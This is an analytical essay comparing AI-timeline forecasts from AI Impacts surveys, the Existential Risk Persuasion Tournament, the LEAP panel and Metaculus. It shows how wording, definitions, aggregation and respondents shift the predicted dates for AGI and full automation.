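For HLMI, changing the format doubles the wait for a 50% chance, from 20 years to 40. The fitted curves give similar figures, 17 years and 34. Changing the definition from HLMI to FAOL has a larger effect. In the first format, it lengthens the wait from 20 years to 70. In the second, the median chance of FAOL is only 10% at 50 years, so the wait for a 50% chance is beyond the range the questions cover.

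The longest fixed period was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues attribute the difference to a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept so that the results would stay comparable. Both groups gave answers for 20 years, so those can be compared directly. When the years were fixed, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. When the probabilities were fixed, it was 50% for HLMI and below 10% for FAOL, for which the median respondent didn't reach 10% until 40 years out. Changing the format therefore moves the HLMI forecast by 20 percentage points, while changing the definition moves the forecast by 28 points when the years are fixed and by more than 40 when the probabilities are fixed.

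The question format also affects forecasts for a single job. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that retail sales work would be automated by 2043 was 50%. Adamczewski shows that among people who named years, about 85% put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier. In 2016, people who named years expected HLMI about 29% sooner than people who gave probabilities, in a regression that controlled for region, seniority, gender and citations.

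Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the survey team gives them equal weight. Most other surveys use only one format, so a fair comparison has to use answers from that same format. AI Impacts' *some survey results* compares the 2016 survey with earlier ones this way. The earlier surveys asked people to name years, and their medians for something like HLMI ranged from 2035 to 2050. The post compares these with the 2016 median from the same format, 2057, and leaves out the combined figure. The 2016 survey also used a stricter definition, which may explain its later date.

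Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a longer definition of AI safety research that added work on bias to the examples, and found no significant change in how much priority people thought the research deserved. Other changes produce conflicting answers. The median chance respondents gave that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similar permanent loss of power was 5%. A different random group gave 10% for the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, although that is only one of the ways AI could cause it. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

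### How far each forecast moved

The choice of target also determines how much experts appear to have changed their minds. Between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, the median year for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for the 32 single tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

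The two broad forecasts fell by about the same proportion. The wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 93, each a drop of a little over a third. The same revision in how fast people expect AI to improve takes more years off a distant date than off a near one. The forecasts for the tasks probably moved less, even in proportion. For example, a task that was ten years away in 2022 and then moved a year earlier would be eight years away in 2023, a drop of one fifth.

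Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved a year earlier while the FAOL forecast moved 26 years later, so whether researchers appear to have become more optimistic depends on which question is used. Some of the FAOL change may be noise, because fewer than 100 people answered that question in 2016. The direction of change can also depend on which probability is compared. Between 2016 and 2023, the year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, but the year for a 10% chance moved from 2025 to 2027.

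FAOL dates also depend on extrapolation. Respondents who gave probabilities answered only about dates within 50 years, so a median of 93 years (2116) depends on how the fitted curves continue past that point. Every curve eventually reaches 100%, even for a respondent who thinks full automation may never happen.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as coming soon, so the 2023 answers are the latest published. The journal version came out in October 2025, when its 2047 forecast was already two years old. The wording result is less dated than the forecasts, because the gap appeared in three surveys over seven years and so probably doesn't depend on the state of AI at the time of any one survey.

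### Merging the two questions

Adamczewski proposes replacing the two forecasts with one. He pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL and gets a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give each question equal weight.

He also combines the individual forecasts differently, taking the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the mean, which the survey team uses. For early years, when most people give low probabilities, one optimist can raise the mean well above the median, as in the earlier example of 10%, 20% and 90%. For late years, one skeptic can hold the mean down. If three people put the chance of full automation by 2100 at 5%, 95% and 98%, the mean is 66% and the median is 95%. Using the median therefore lowers the group's probabilities for early years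 and raises them for late years, which makes the group look more certain.

His results show the effect. With means, his calculation gives an 80% chance of HLMI by 2110 and of FAOL by 2843. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either. Pooling alone could not cause this, because an average of two curves has to lie between them. The merged forecast also goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone, even though the merged forecast contains much more disagreement.

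Adamczewski thinks that using the median has a large effect on the numbers, but he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. One advantage of the median is that it gives the same curve whether an analyst combines people's probabilities for a given year or their years for a given probability. The mean works badly for years because some respondents wrote that full automation would never happen, and the survey team recorded this as 100 million years. As a result, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years.

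The median can be unreliable too, when opinion splits into two camps. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave FAOL a probability near zero and many others gave it one near 100%, with few in between. The median then depends on which camp is slightly larger, and it could move from one end to the other if a few respondents changed their answers. His other technical change, replacing the survey team's curves with ones that pass exactly through each person's three answers, barely alters the result.

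One argument for merging the two questions is that they are defined so similarly that they can pass for versions of one. The survey team already merges the two formats despite the large difference between them, so keeping the definitions apart is somewhat inconsistent. A merged date would also take account of the answers people leave out when two dates are published, since they mostly repeat the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

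One objection to merging the answers is that the resulting median, 2073, may not be a forecast of anything. If respondents understood the questions differently, the merged curve combines forecasts of two events, and its median depends on the decision to weight them equally. Merging also mixes disagreement among experts with sensitivity to wording. Adamczewski reports that the middle half of the pooled answers put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, and he describes this range as disagreement among experts. In a footnote he concedes that part of it comes from the wording, and that a purist might instead call expert opinion unstable. He replies that combining things that are only partly alike is a normal part of science.

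His argument is reasonable for a newspaper that will print only one number, but weaker for anyone comparing the survey with other forecasts, who needs to know which wording produced which date. Merging the answers hides a 69-year gap between the medians of two random halves of respondents from the same profession, and the merged date, 2073, is decades away from either median.

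## Surveys that ask the same people about several milestones

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to forecast either high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labor, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates. Other surveys ask the same people about several milestones, which keeps the respondents and the survey date fixed. If the question format and aggregation also match, a gap between two answers comes either from differences between the milestones or from respondents holding inconsistent views.

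An event can't be more likely than one it requires. If a group's median forecasts break this rule, and the same people answered both questions, at least one of them has contradicted themselves. Often, though, some people skip a question or drop out, so the medians describe two overlapping groups.

Asking every respondent about every milestone also creates a problem that random assignment avoids. The first answer can anchor the next, and people who see two similar questions may adjust their answers to look consistent. If the same researchers had forecast HLMI and FAOL side by side, many would probably have noticed the resemblance and given closer dates, even though they knew no more about either.

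### Five levels of automation in 2018

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in summer 2018. They collected 406 email addresses, and 164 people completed the survey. They took transformative AI to mean AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but instead of using the term in their questions, they asked when AI could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. For 90% and 99%, they asked both about many specialized systems working together and about a single broadly capable system.

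| Share of paid tasks | Done by | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Specialized systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Specialized systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Specialized systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

These medians are in logical order, although the two 99% targets tie at 50 years. Going from half of all tasks to nearly all of them multiplies the median wait by five, from 10 years (2028) to 50 (2068). The choice of respondents had a smaller effect. In a regression that controlled for job, region and gender, people at the conference on human-level AI gave waits for the four harder levels that were about half as long as those given by people at the other two conferences.

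Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the lower levels have the earliest dates and the least uncertainty. This is true when uncertainty is measured in years, since the 10% and 90% points are 23.5 years apart for the easiest level and 70 years apart for the hardest. But the easiest level has a shorter range mainly because it is expected sooner. It is more uncertain in proportion to the wait, because its 90% point is 5.7 times as far away as its 10% point, compared with 3.3 times for the hardest level.

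The order of the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey presented the levels in ascending order. Someone who has just written "10 years" for half of all tasks is unlikely to write "8 years" for 90% of them. The medians of 10, 25 and 50 years also suggest that many people picked round numbers. But the 10-year median is fairly close to what the same people's answers to another question imply. When they estimated what share of tasks AI could do in five years and in ten, their median answers were 40% and 60%, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% after seven and a half years.

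The survey's averages break the logical order. The average wait for a 50% chance at the 90% level was 65 years for specialized systems and 61 for a single system, although a single system that could do all those tasks would satisfy both descriptions. Every respondent may still have been consistent, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and excluded it. This removed eight people from the single-system question and six from the specialized-systems question. A person who answered 4,000 years for specialized systems and 6,000 for a single one would raise the first average and be left out of the second.

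Extreme answers affect medians much less, but leaving out the people who answered "never" still shifts them a little. Fifteen respondents answered "never" for the 99% levels and five did for the easiest level. These exclusions remove the most skeptics from the hardest targets, so the gap between easy and hard targets looks slightly smaller than the whole group believed it to be.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

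The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months and closed on October 31, 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post written with the Institute, collects the tournament's forecasts about AI. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of whom specialized in AI and others in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasoning and could revise their answers. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organizers rewarded long-run answers by "reciprocal scoring," which compares a person's forecasts with those of other participants.

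A follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, without team discussion or rewards for accuracy. Together, the tournament and the follow-up asked about four targets that people might loosely call "advanced AI."

| Target | Asked in | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Tournament | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 3%, 45.5%, 85% | 9%, 46%, 87% |
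| One system passes a four-part test | Tournament | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI, as full substitution for labor, by 2070 | Follow-up | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | Follow-up | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| The same growth, by 2100 | Follow-up | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The same growth, by 2100 | Tournament | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |

The four-part test requires a single, publicly known system that can

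- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out;
- answer questions well across diverse fields;
- do well on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

Models that finish a week of software work can easily answer interview questions, so the date now depends mostly on the other requirements and on a single system meeting them all.

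The superforecasters' 90% interval for this target ran from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' from 2029 to 2097. The two groups' medians were 14 years apart, even though both answered the same question. One team wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they extrapolated from the last few years or looked back over AI's 75-year history of failed predictions.

The Bostrom question has no published median year, but a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 answers gives about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. Those dates are later than the same groups' dates for the four-part test, by 17 years for superforecasters and 10 for experts. Hadshar also concludes that superforecasters treated the test as the easier milestone. On these estimates, changing the target moves the date by 10 to 17 years and changing the group moves it by 14 to 21, so neither clearly has the larger effect.

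The Bostrom question defines AGI oddly, by one man's judgment instead of a list of abilities, so forecasters have to guess what would convince him. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 104 in 2077. Much of the probability that superforecasters added after 2050 makes sense only if they expected someone else to judge in his place, or if they took his name as shorthand for AGI arriving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the question among those that resolve in 2030, which gives it an early test.

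### Two versions of AGI in the tournament

The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human workers, or AI that had changed the world as profoundly as that would. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 25%. Superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and the straight line puts that chance at about 42% by 2070. For experts, the straight line gives 61% by 2070.

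These answers can all be consistent. Bostrom might accept a system as AGI while plumbers and nurses were still cheaper than robots, and full substitution would then come later or not at all. But the conditions changed along with the definition. In the tournament, people had discussed each question for months and had something to gain from a good answer. The discussion seems to have brought the superforecasters closer to agreement, as the standard deviation of their estimates on the Bostrom question fell by 42%. It roughly tripled among the AI experts, but there were only five of them, so a single person could have caused the increase.

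The respondents changed too. Hadshar checks whether this matters by recalculating the tournament medians for only the people who also took the follow-up, and the medians hardly move. But at most 31 of the superforecasters who took the follow-up had answered any part of the Bostrom question, while 78 answered the follow-up question about AGI. At least 47 of the people behind the 13% figure therefore had not answered the Bostrom question. A full comparison would also exclude them from the follow-up median.

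One comparison within the follow-up avoids most of these problems. Respondents also said how far they agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years," or by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 26% had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more. Among experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. The two extra years can't account for gaps this large. People seem to agree with a statement more readily than they give it a probability of 50% or more, so a poll that reports the share of experts who "expect AGI" isn't comparable with one that reports their probabilities.

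### AGI without explosive growth

The follow-up's growth target, called "transformative AI," requires world output, after inflation, to exceed 115% of the highest level in any earlier year. A rebound from a slump therefore doesn't count. World output has recently grown about 3% in a normal year, so the target is roughly five times the usual pace.

Suppose that such growth can't happen without AGI, in the sense of the Bostrom question. A forecaster who held the superforecasters' median views from the tournament would then believe that

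P(growth by 2100, given AGI by 2100) = 2.75% / 74.8% ≈ 3.7%.

She would think AGI very likely this century but give it less than a 4% chance of producing even one year of 15% growth by 2100. This assumes that only AGI could cause such growth. If something else could also cause it, some of the 2.75% would come from futures without AGI, and the chance of such growth given AGI would be even lower.

Timing could be part of the explanation, since AGI that arrived in 2095 would have little time to affect the economy. But even if such growth occurred only in futures with AGI by 2050, its probability in those futures would be at most 2.75% / 20.5%, or 13%, so AGI would probably not produce even one year of it in half a century.

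If AGI is defined as full substitution for labor instead of by Bostrom's judgment, the ratio of the follow-up medians for 2070 is 3.8% / 13%, or 29%. For all experts, the ratio is 22% with the tournament figures and 64% with the follow-up figures. Estimates of how likely forecasters think AGI is to cause explosive growth can therefore range from 4% to 64%, depending on the group and the definition of AGI.

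These ratios use the median answers to two questions, and perhaps no participant gave both answers. About a quarter of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, even though the median was 13%. The people who thought AGI likely may also have been the ones who thought rapid growth likely. Taking the median of each person's ratio would settle this, but only for people who answered both questions.

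### A probability that falls as time passes

In the follow-up, every group gave a lower median probability of growth above 15% by 2100 than by 2070. The medians fell from 3.8% to 3% for superforecasters, from 16% to 10% for all experts and from 15% to 5% for AI experts. Growth above 15% by 2070 would also count as growth above 15% by 2100, so the probability for 2100 must be at least as high.

A change in who answered is an unlikely explanation, because the number of answers was the same for both deadlines: 78 superforecasters and 58 experts, 23 of whom were AI experts. Using medians can't explain it either, because if every respondent's answers are in the right order, the medians are too.

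So some people contradicted themselves, but we can't tell how many from the medians. Of the 23 AI experts, at least 12 must have given 15% or more for 2070, and at least 12 must have given 5% or less for 2100. If the same 23 people answered both questions, at least one person did both. That person could have caused the entire fall if the 11 people below the 2070 median all gave 5% or less both times. But the median also fell among superforecasters, a separate group, so one person's mistake is less likely to be the full explanation.

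Carelessness probably played a part, since nobody earned anything for accuracy in the follow-up, but the wording may have too. The question about 2070 used the term "transformative AI" and defined it by growth, while the question about 2100 mentioned only output. Some people may have answered the first with a general idea of transformative AI in mind and paid little attention to the number in the definition. If so, their answers for 2070 are too high as forecasts of growth. Capping the superforecasters' 2070 figure at the 3% they gave for 2100 lowers the chance of growth given full substitution from 29% to 23%.

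The AI experts also gave the growth milestone a 25% chance of happening by 2100 in the tournament and a 5% chance in the follow-up. A change of respondents is a good explanation for this drop, because the first figure comes from five people and the second from 23.

### Wave 8 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy organizations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The spring 2026 survey was the panel's eighth wave.

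| Target | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance that most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year of that agreement, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

Experts and superforecasters differ by two or three years on each date, while the two targets are 20 years apart for experts and 19 for superforecasters. In this survey, unlike the tournament, the forecast date depends far more on the target than on which of these groups answered. The actual gap between targets for experts is about 27 years, because their unconditional AGI date is around 2057.

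The AGI definition's 90th-percentile standard is based on how professionals performed in 2025, so it stays the same even if people get better at their jobs. But a majority of panelists must agree that the definition has been met, so forecasters are partly predicting opinion, as in the Bostrom question. A panel's judgment is more reliable than one philosopher's, but its members may be slow to agree, and different people may be on it by 2050. A forecaster who expects the technology in 2045 but thinks the panel will take another five years to agree should answer 2050.

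The Forecasting Research Institute also gives a different definition in a footnote to its post on the survey, where AGI arrives when a commercial system first beats the best humans at nearly all non-physical work tasks. This is stricter about quality than the main text, which uses the 90th percentile. But it has no limit on cost, doesn't require success in every occupation and doesn't depend on a vote, so either definition could be met first. The main text presents its criteria as part of the forecasting question, so the 2050 date most likely refers to those, and a reader who uses the footnote's definition would apply the date to a different event.

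### A slowdown hidden in the time-horizon answers

The panel's median answers to its two questions about time horizons imply different rates of progress. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which is 1.2 doublings higher and implies a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, but the experts' median year for reaching eight hours was 2030, three to four years later. That is more than four times as long as the eight months they expected the first 1.2 doublings to take.

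The superforecasters' answers follow the same pattern in a milder form. They expected 1.2 doublings by the end of 2026 and another 1.2 in the one to two years after that. The public expected one doubling, to three hours, by the end of that year and thought the remaining 1.4 doublings would take at least a decade.

The question format is a more likely cause than three groups all expecting a sharp slowdown to begin in January 2027. LEAP supplies past data with its questions, and Murphy and colleagues show a survey tool in which people can answer by dragging points on a chart. People asked for the level at the end of the year may simply continue the line, while those asked for the year of a milestone may guess based on how hard it sounds and choose 2030 because it is a round number.

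If the experts had assumed the pace implied by their own short-range forecast, they would have predicted eight-hour tasks in the second half of 2027, which would widen the gap to their AGI date by about three years. The 20-year gap between the headline medians therefore reflects a real difference between the targets, but some inconsistency in the experts' answers makes it look smaller.

### The Technological Richter Scale

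Wave 8 also asked about AI's impact on society by the end of 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. The scale ranks inventions by their impact and, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, is roughly logarithmic. Each level stands for about ten times the impact of the one below, and higher levels are rarer. Panelists divided 100% among six levels.

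| Level | Description | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Technology of the month, year or decade | A leading brand of windshield wipers; the VCR; credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | An epoch-defining event for the planet | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

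This target is very broad, and Murphy and colleagues state that the question will never resolve because it is "inherently subjective." Two people can agree completely about what AI will do by 2040 and still choose different levels. The blogger thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, accepts the scale but disputes several of Silver's placements, moving the blockchain from level 7 to a low 6 at best. He also finds it hard to imagine AI reaching level 9 without reaching level 10 soon afterwards. Experts gave level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10, so many of them either disagree with him or have a more modest idea of what level 9 involves.

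The expert averages put a 35% chance on level 9 or higher by 2040. The same panel's median forecasts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, about a 27% chance of arriving by 2040, which together imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by 2040. Taken at face value, these figures imply that experts see at least a 13% chance of AI matching agriculture or the Industrial Revolution by 2040 without most panelists agreeing that AGI exists. The forecasts are compatible because AI that failed the AGI test in a few occupations could still change history, and the panel might be slow to recognize AGI.

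The whole difference could also come from how the answers were aggregated. The scale results are averages and the AGI results are medians, and a few high answers raise an average more than a median. The Institute would have to report the same statistic for both questions to show whether experts really expect an Industrial Revolution before AGI.

LEAP first asked the scale question in the summer of 2025 and asked it again nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Each point on the scale is a tenfold increase in impact, so the experts' rise, taken literally, means about 60% more impact. Individual answers changed much more than the averages: 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.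 Some of them had surely changed their minds about AI, but nearly as many made large moves down as up, so others may only have read the scale differently the second time.

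## Comparing forecasts from separate sources

Most comparisons of AI forecasts put headline years from different sources side by side. A reader might see 2030 from the forecasting platform Metaculus next to 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute, for example. These comparisons are the easiest to make but provide the weakest evidence, because the target, respondents, date and question format usually all differ between sources. The aggregation rule and stated conditions may differ too, and readers can't tell from the gap in years how much each difference contributed to it. By contrast, a randomized wording experiment changes little besides the question, and a survey about several milestones keeps the same respondents and date.

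Agreement between sources is just as hard to interpret. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money market about a demanding Turing test, wrote that the Manifold and Metaculus forecasts for AGI had once been far apart but were now both 2030, "with different definitions though". The Metaculus question requires an AI to pass a Turing test and three other tests. If the two Turing tests are equally hard, the Metaculus date should be later, unless people expect the Turing test to be the last of the four to be passed. Forecasters on the two sites may therefore disagree even though the years match.

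### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus combines its users' probability forecasts into a community forecast. Two of its questions are among the most quoted sources of AGI dates. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier one, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), asked seven months later, is the harder one. Both require a single unified system to meet four criteria.

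| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Solve Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average at least 90% on a test covering many fields |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT math from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark, counting only the first answer |
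| Acting in a world | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

The first set of tasks is supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the second need only be possible for some humans. One demonstration of the model-building, or of something similar enough, would count. Under the criteria reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, Metaculus administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

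In July 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. The median for general AI was November 8, 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The latest median on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* is April 15, 2030.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
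|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 or later | | April 2030 |

The older forecast history of Metaculus's general question is less reliable. The question opened in August 2020, but its criteria mention a model kit from "circa-2021", so Metaculus must have changed the wording after people had started forecasting. Sarma and colleagues report that the median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The new wording could explain some of that fall.

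### Tests that nobody has a reason to run

Between mid-October 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier by three years, while the median for weakly general AI moved later by about three weeks. If forecasters had come to expect faster progress, both dates should have moved earlier. The most likely explanation is that the easier question, on weakly general AI, no longer depends much on what AI can do.

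In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had already met three of the four weakly general criteria, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. These are three separate models rather than one unified system, but a newer model can presumably do what all three could.

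The remaining obstacles are mostly formal. The Loebner Prize contest no longer takes place, so somebody has to decide what counts as an equivalent. Companies train their chatbots to say that they are AI and to refuse some requests, which makes them easy for judges to identify. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish enough about their data to show otherwise. AI companies also have no financial incentive to have their best models spend 100 hours playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game from the 1980s.

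The forecast date therefore depends partly on when forecasters expect someone to run the tests and Metaculus to accept the result. In July, they gave a 25% chance that this would happen by September 23, less than three months away. That makes sense if many of them thought the abilities already existed.

The general question has a similar problem. Its knowledge test and programming problems are several years old, and current models should pass both easily, which leaves the robotics criterion and the long Turing test. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a March 2025 review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, criticizes the definition as too strict because robotics lags behind other abilities, so AI might do remote jobs or scientific research long before it can build the car. The review also calls the definition too loose because it doesn't test for long projects or new scientific ideas,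 so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

So far the first problem has been the bigger one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra had formalized and verified the proof. The Metaculus question is still open because no single system has shown that it can do everything on the list, including the model car.

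Sarma and colleagues argue that checkable criteria narrow a target and so make its date too early. This holds if AGI in the broad sense would pass every test on the list, because AI would then complete the list no later than it reached AGI. High-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys covers every task, so it should include the model car task. The argument fails for a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work, since AI could meet that definition before passing every test. The argument also leaves out the delay before anyone runs the tests, which makes dates later. For the weakly general question, that delay may now affect the date more than the low bar does.

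The same report also gives reasons unrelated to definitions for distrusting platform forecasts. Participants may be unusually enthusiastic about technology. On real-money markets, a bet on a distant event ties up capital for years, which keeps trading volume low. A wealthy trader with a stake in AI could also move the market price to influence public opinion.

### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, step by step

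The latest Metaculus median for general AI is 20 years earlier than the expert median for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey. The first step in a fairer comparison is to check how the two definitions differ.

| | Metaculus, general AI | Forecasting Research Institute, AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | A knowledge test and programming problems | Beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks |
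| Physical work | Builds a model car | Excluded |
| Passing as human | Two-hour Turing test | Not required |
| Cost | No limit | At most five times the cost of human labor |
| Availability | Publicly announced | Commercially available |
| Who decides | Metaculus | A majority of the expert panel |

A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, so logically either date could come first. A system that passes all four Metaculus tests but loses track of month-long projects, or costs fifty times as much as an employee, would count as general AI on Metaculus but fail the Institute's test. If a cheap system outperformed lawyers, accountants and programmers but couldn't control a robot arm well enough to build the car, the panel could vote that AGI exists while the Metaculus question stayed open. Overall, the Institute's definition seems much harder to meet because it covers so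 many occupations.

The second step is to compare forecasts made at the same time. The Metaculus median was September 2032 in mid-March and November 2030 in July. A straight line between them suggests a median of about the start of 2032 in April and May, when the Institute ran its survey. That makes the headline gap 18 years instead of 20.

The third step is to remove the Institute's condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave this an 80% chance, so multiplying their conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the unconditional ones. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). A straight line between their 2050 and 2065 points puts that year at about 2057, compared with a conditional median of 2050. The year for a 25% chance moves only from 2039 to about 2042, so the correction is larger at higher probabilities.

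Metaculus users can put probability on dates after 2100, so their forecasts need no such correction. In October 2022 they gave a 17% chance that general AI would arrive after 2100, according to a 2023 review of AI timelines by Epoch AI.

| | Metaculus | Institute's experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest headline medians | April 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
| Both in spring 2026 | Start of 2032 | 2050 | 18 years |
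| Condition removed | Start of 2032 | 2057 | 25 years |

A more careful comparison, which accounts for technical differences between the forecasts, has widened the already long gap between their headline results.

The figure of 2057 is approximate, partly because it combines the median answers to separate questions. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI arriving this century at 95%, 80% and 30%. If it does arrive this century, they put the chance of it arriving by 2057 at 20%, 90% and 60%, respectively. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 60%, gives 48%. But multiplying each person's own two answers gives 19%, 72% and 18%, with a median of 19%.

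The multiplication gives the right answer if people rank in the same order on both questions, with those more confident of AGI this century also expecting it sooner. That is plausible for AGI, but the Institute would have to convert each person's forecast separately to confirm it. The straight line adds a smaller error. The experts' probability per year is lower after 2050 than before, and if it keeps falling gradually, the 62.5% point comes slightly before 2057.

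We can't tell how much of the remaining 25-year gap comes from different definitions and how much from different forecasters, because nobody asked the Institute's panel about the Metaculus criteria or Metaculus users about the Institute's. The panel's superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047, and if their curve has the same shape as the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054. This suggests that replacing AI experts with skilled generalists removes only three of the 25 years.

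An older pair of forecasts better isolates the effect of who is forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed on October 31, 2022, and its four-part test was nearly the same as the Metaculus one, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The tournament's experts had a median of 2046 and its superforecasters 2060. On October 11 that year, Epoch AI recorded a Metaculus median of 2039. The car is probably harder than the game, so the definitions should have made the Metaculus date later, but it was 7 years earlier than the experts' date and 21 years earlier than the superforecasters'. Differences between the people, their incentives and their discussions must explain those gaps, and could also explain part of the gap in 2026.

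### Averages and dashboards

Epoch AI's review is now mainly of historical interest, since its forecasts date from early 2023 or before. It includes five forecasts from explicit models and five based on judgment, and Epoch's staff weighted each by how much they trusted it. The weighted average had a median of 2089 for the model-based forecasts and 2045 for the judgment-based ones.

The forecasts in each average had very different targets. One of the five models estimated when a human brain would first be emulated in detail, and another estimated when the economy would next jump to a faster mode of growth. Among the judgment-based forecasts, the forecasting team Samotsvety had predicted when AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who could consult experts. The AI Impacts survey was about machines that do every task, and the writer Holden Karnofsky had forecast transformative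 AI. An average of these is not a forecast of any one event. Epoch AI's warning that the forecasts were for "slightly different things" understates the problem.

The choice of survey question also mattered. Epoch AI used the 2022 AI Impacts survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which had a median of about 2060. It might equally have used the same survey's forecast for full automation of labor, which was 2164.

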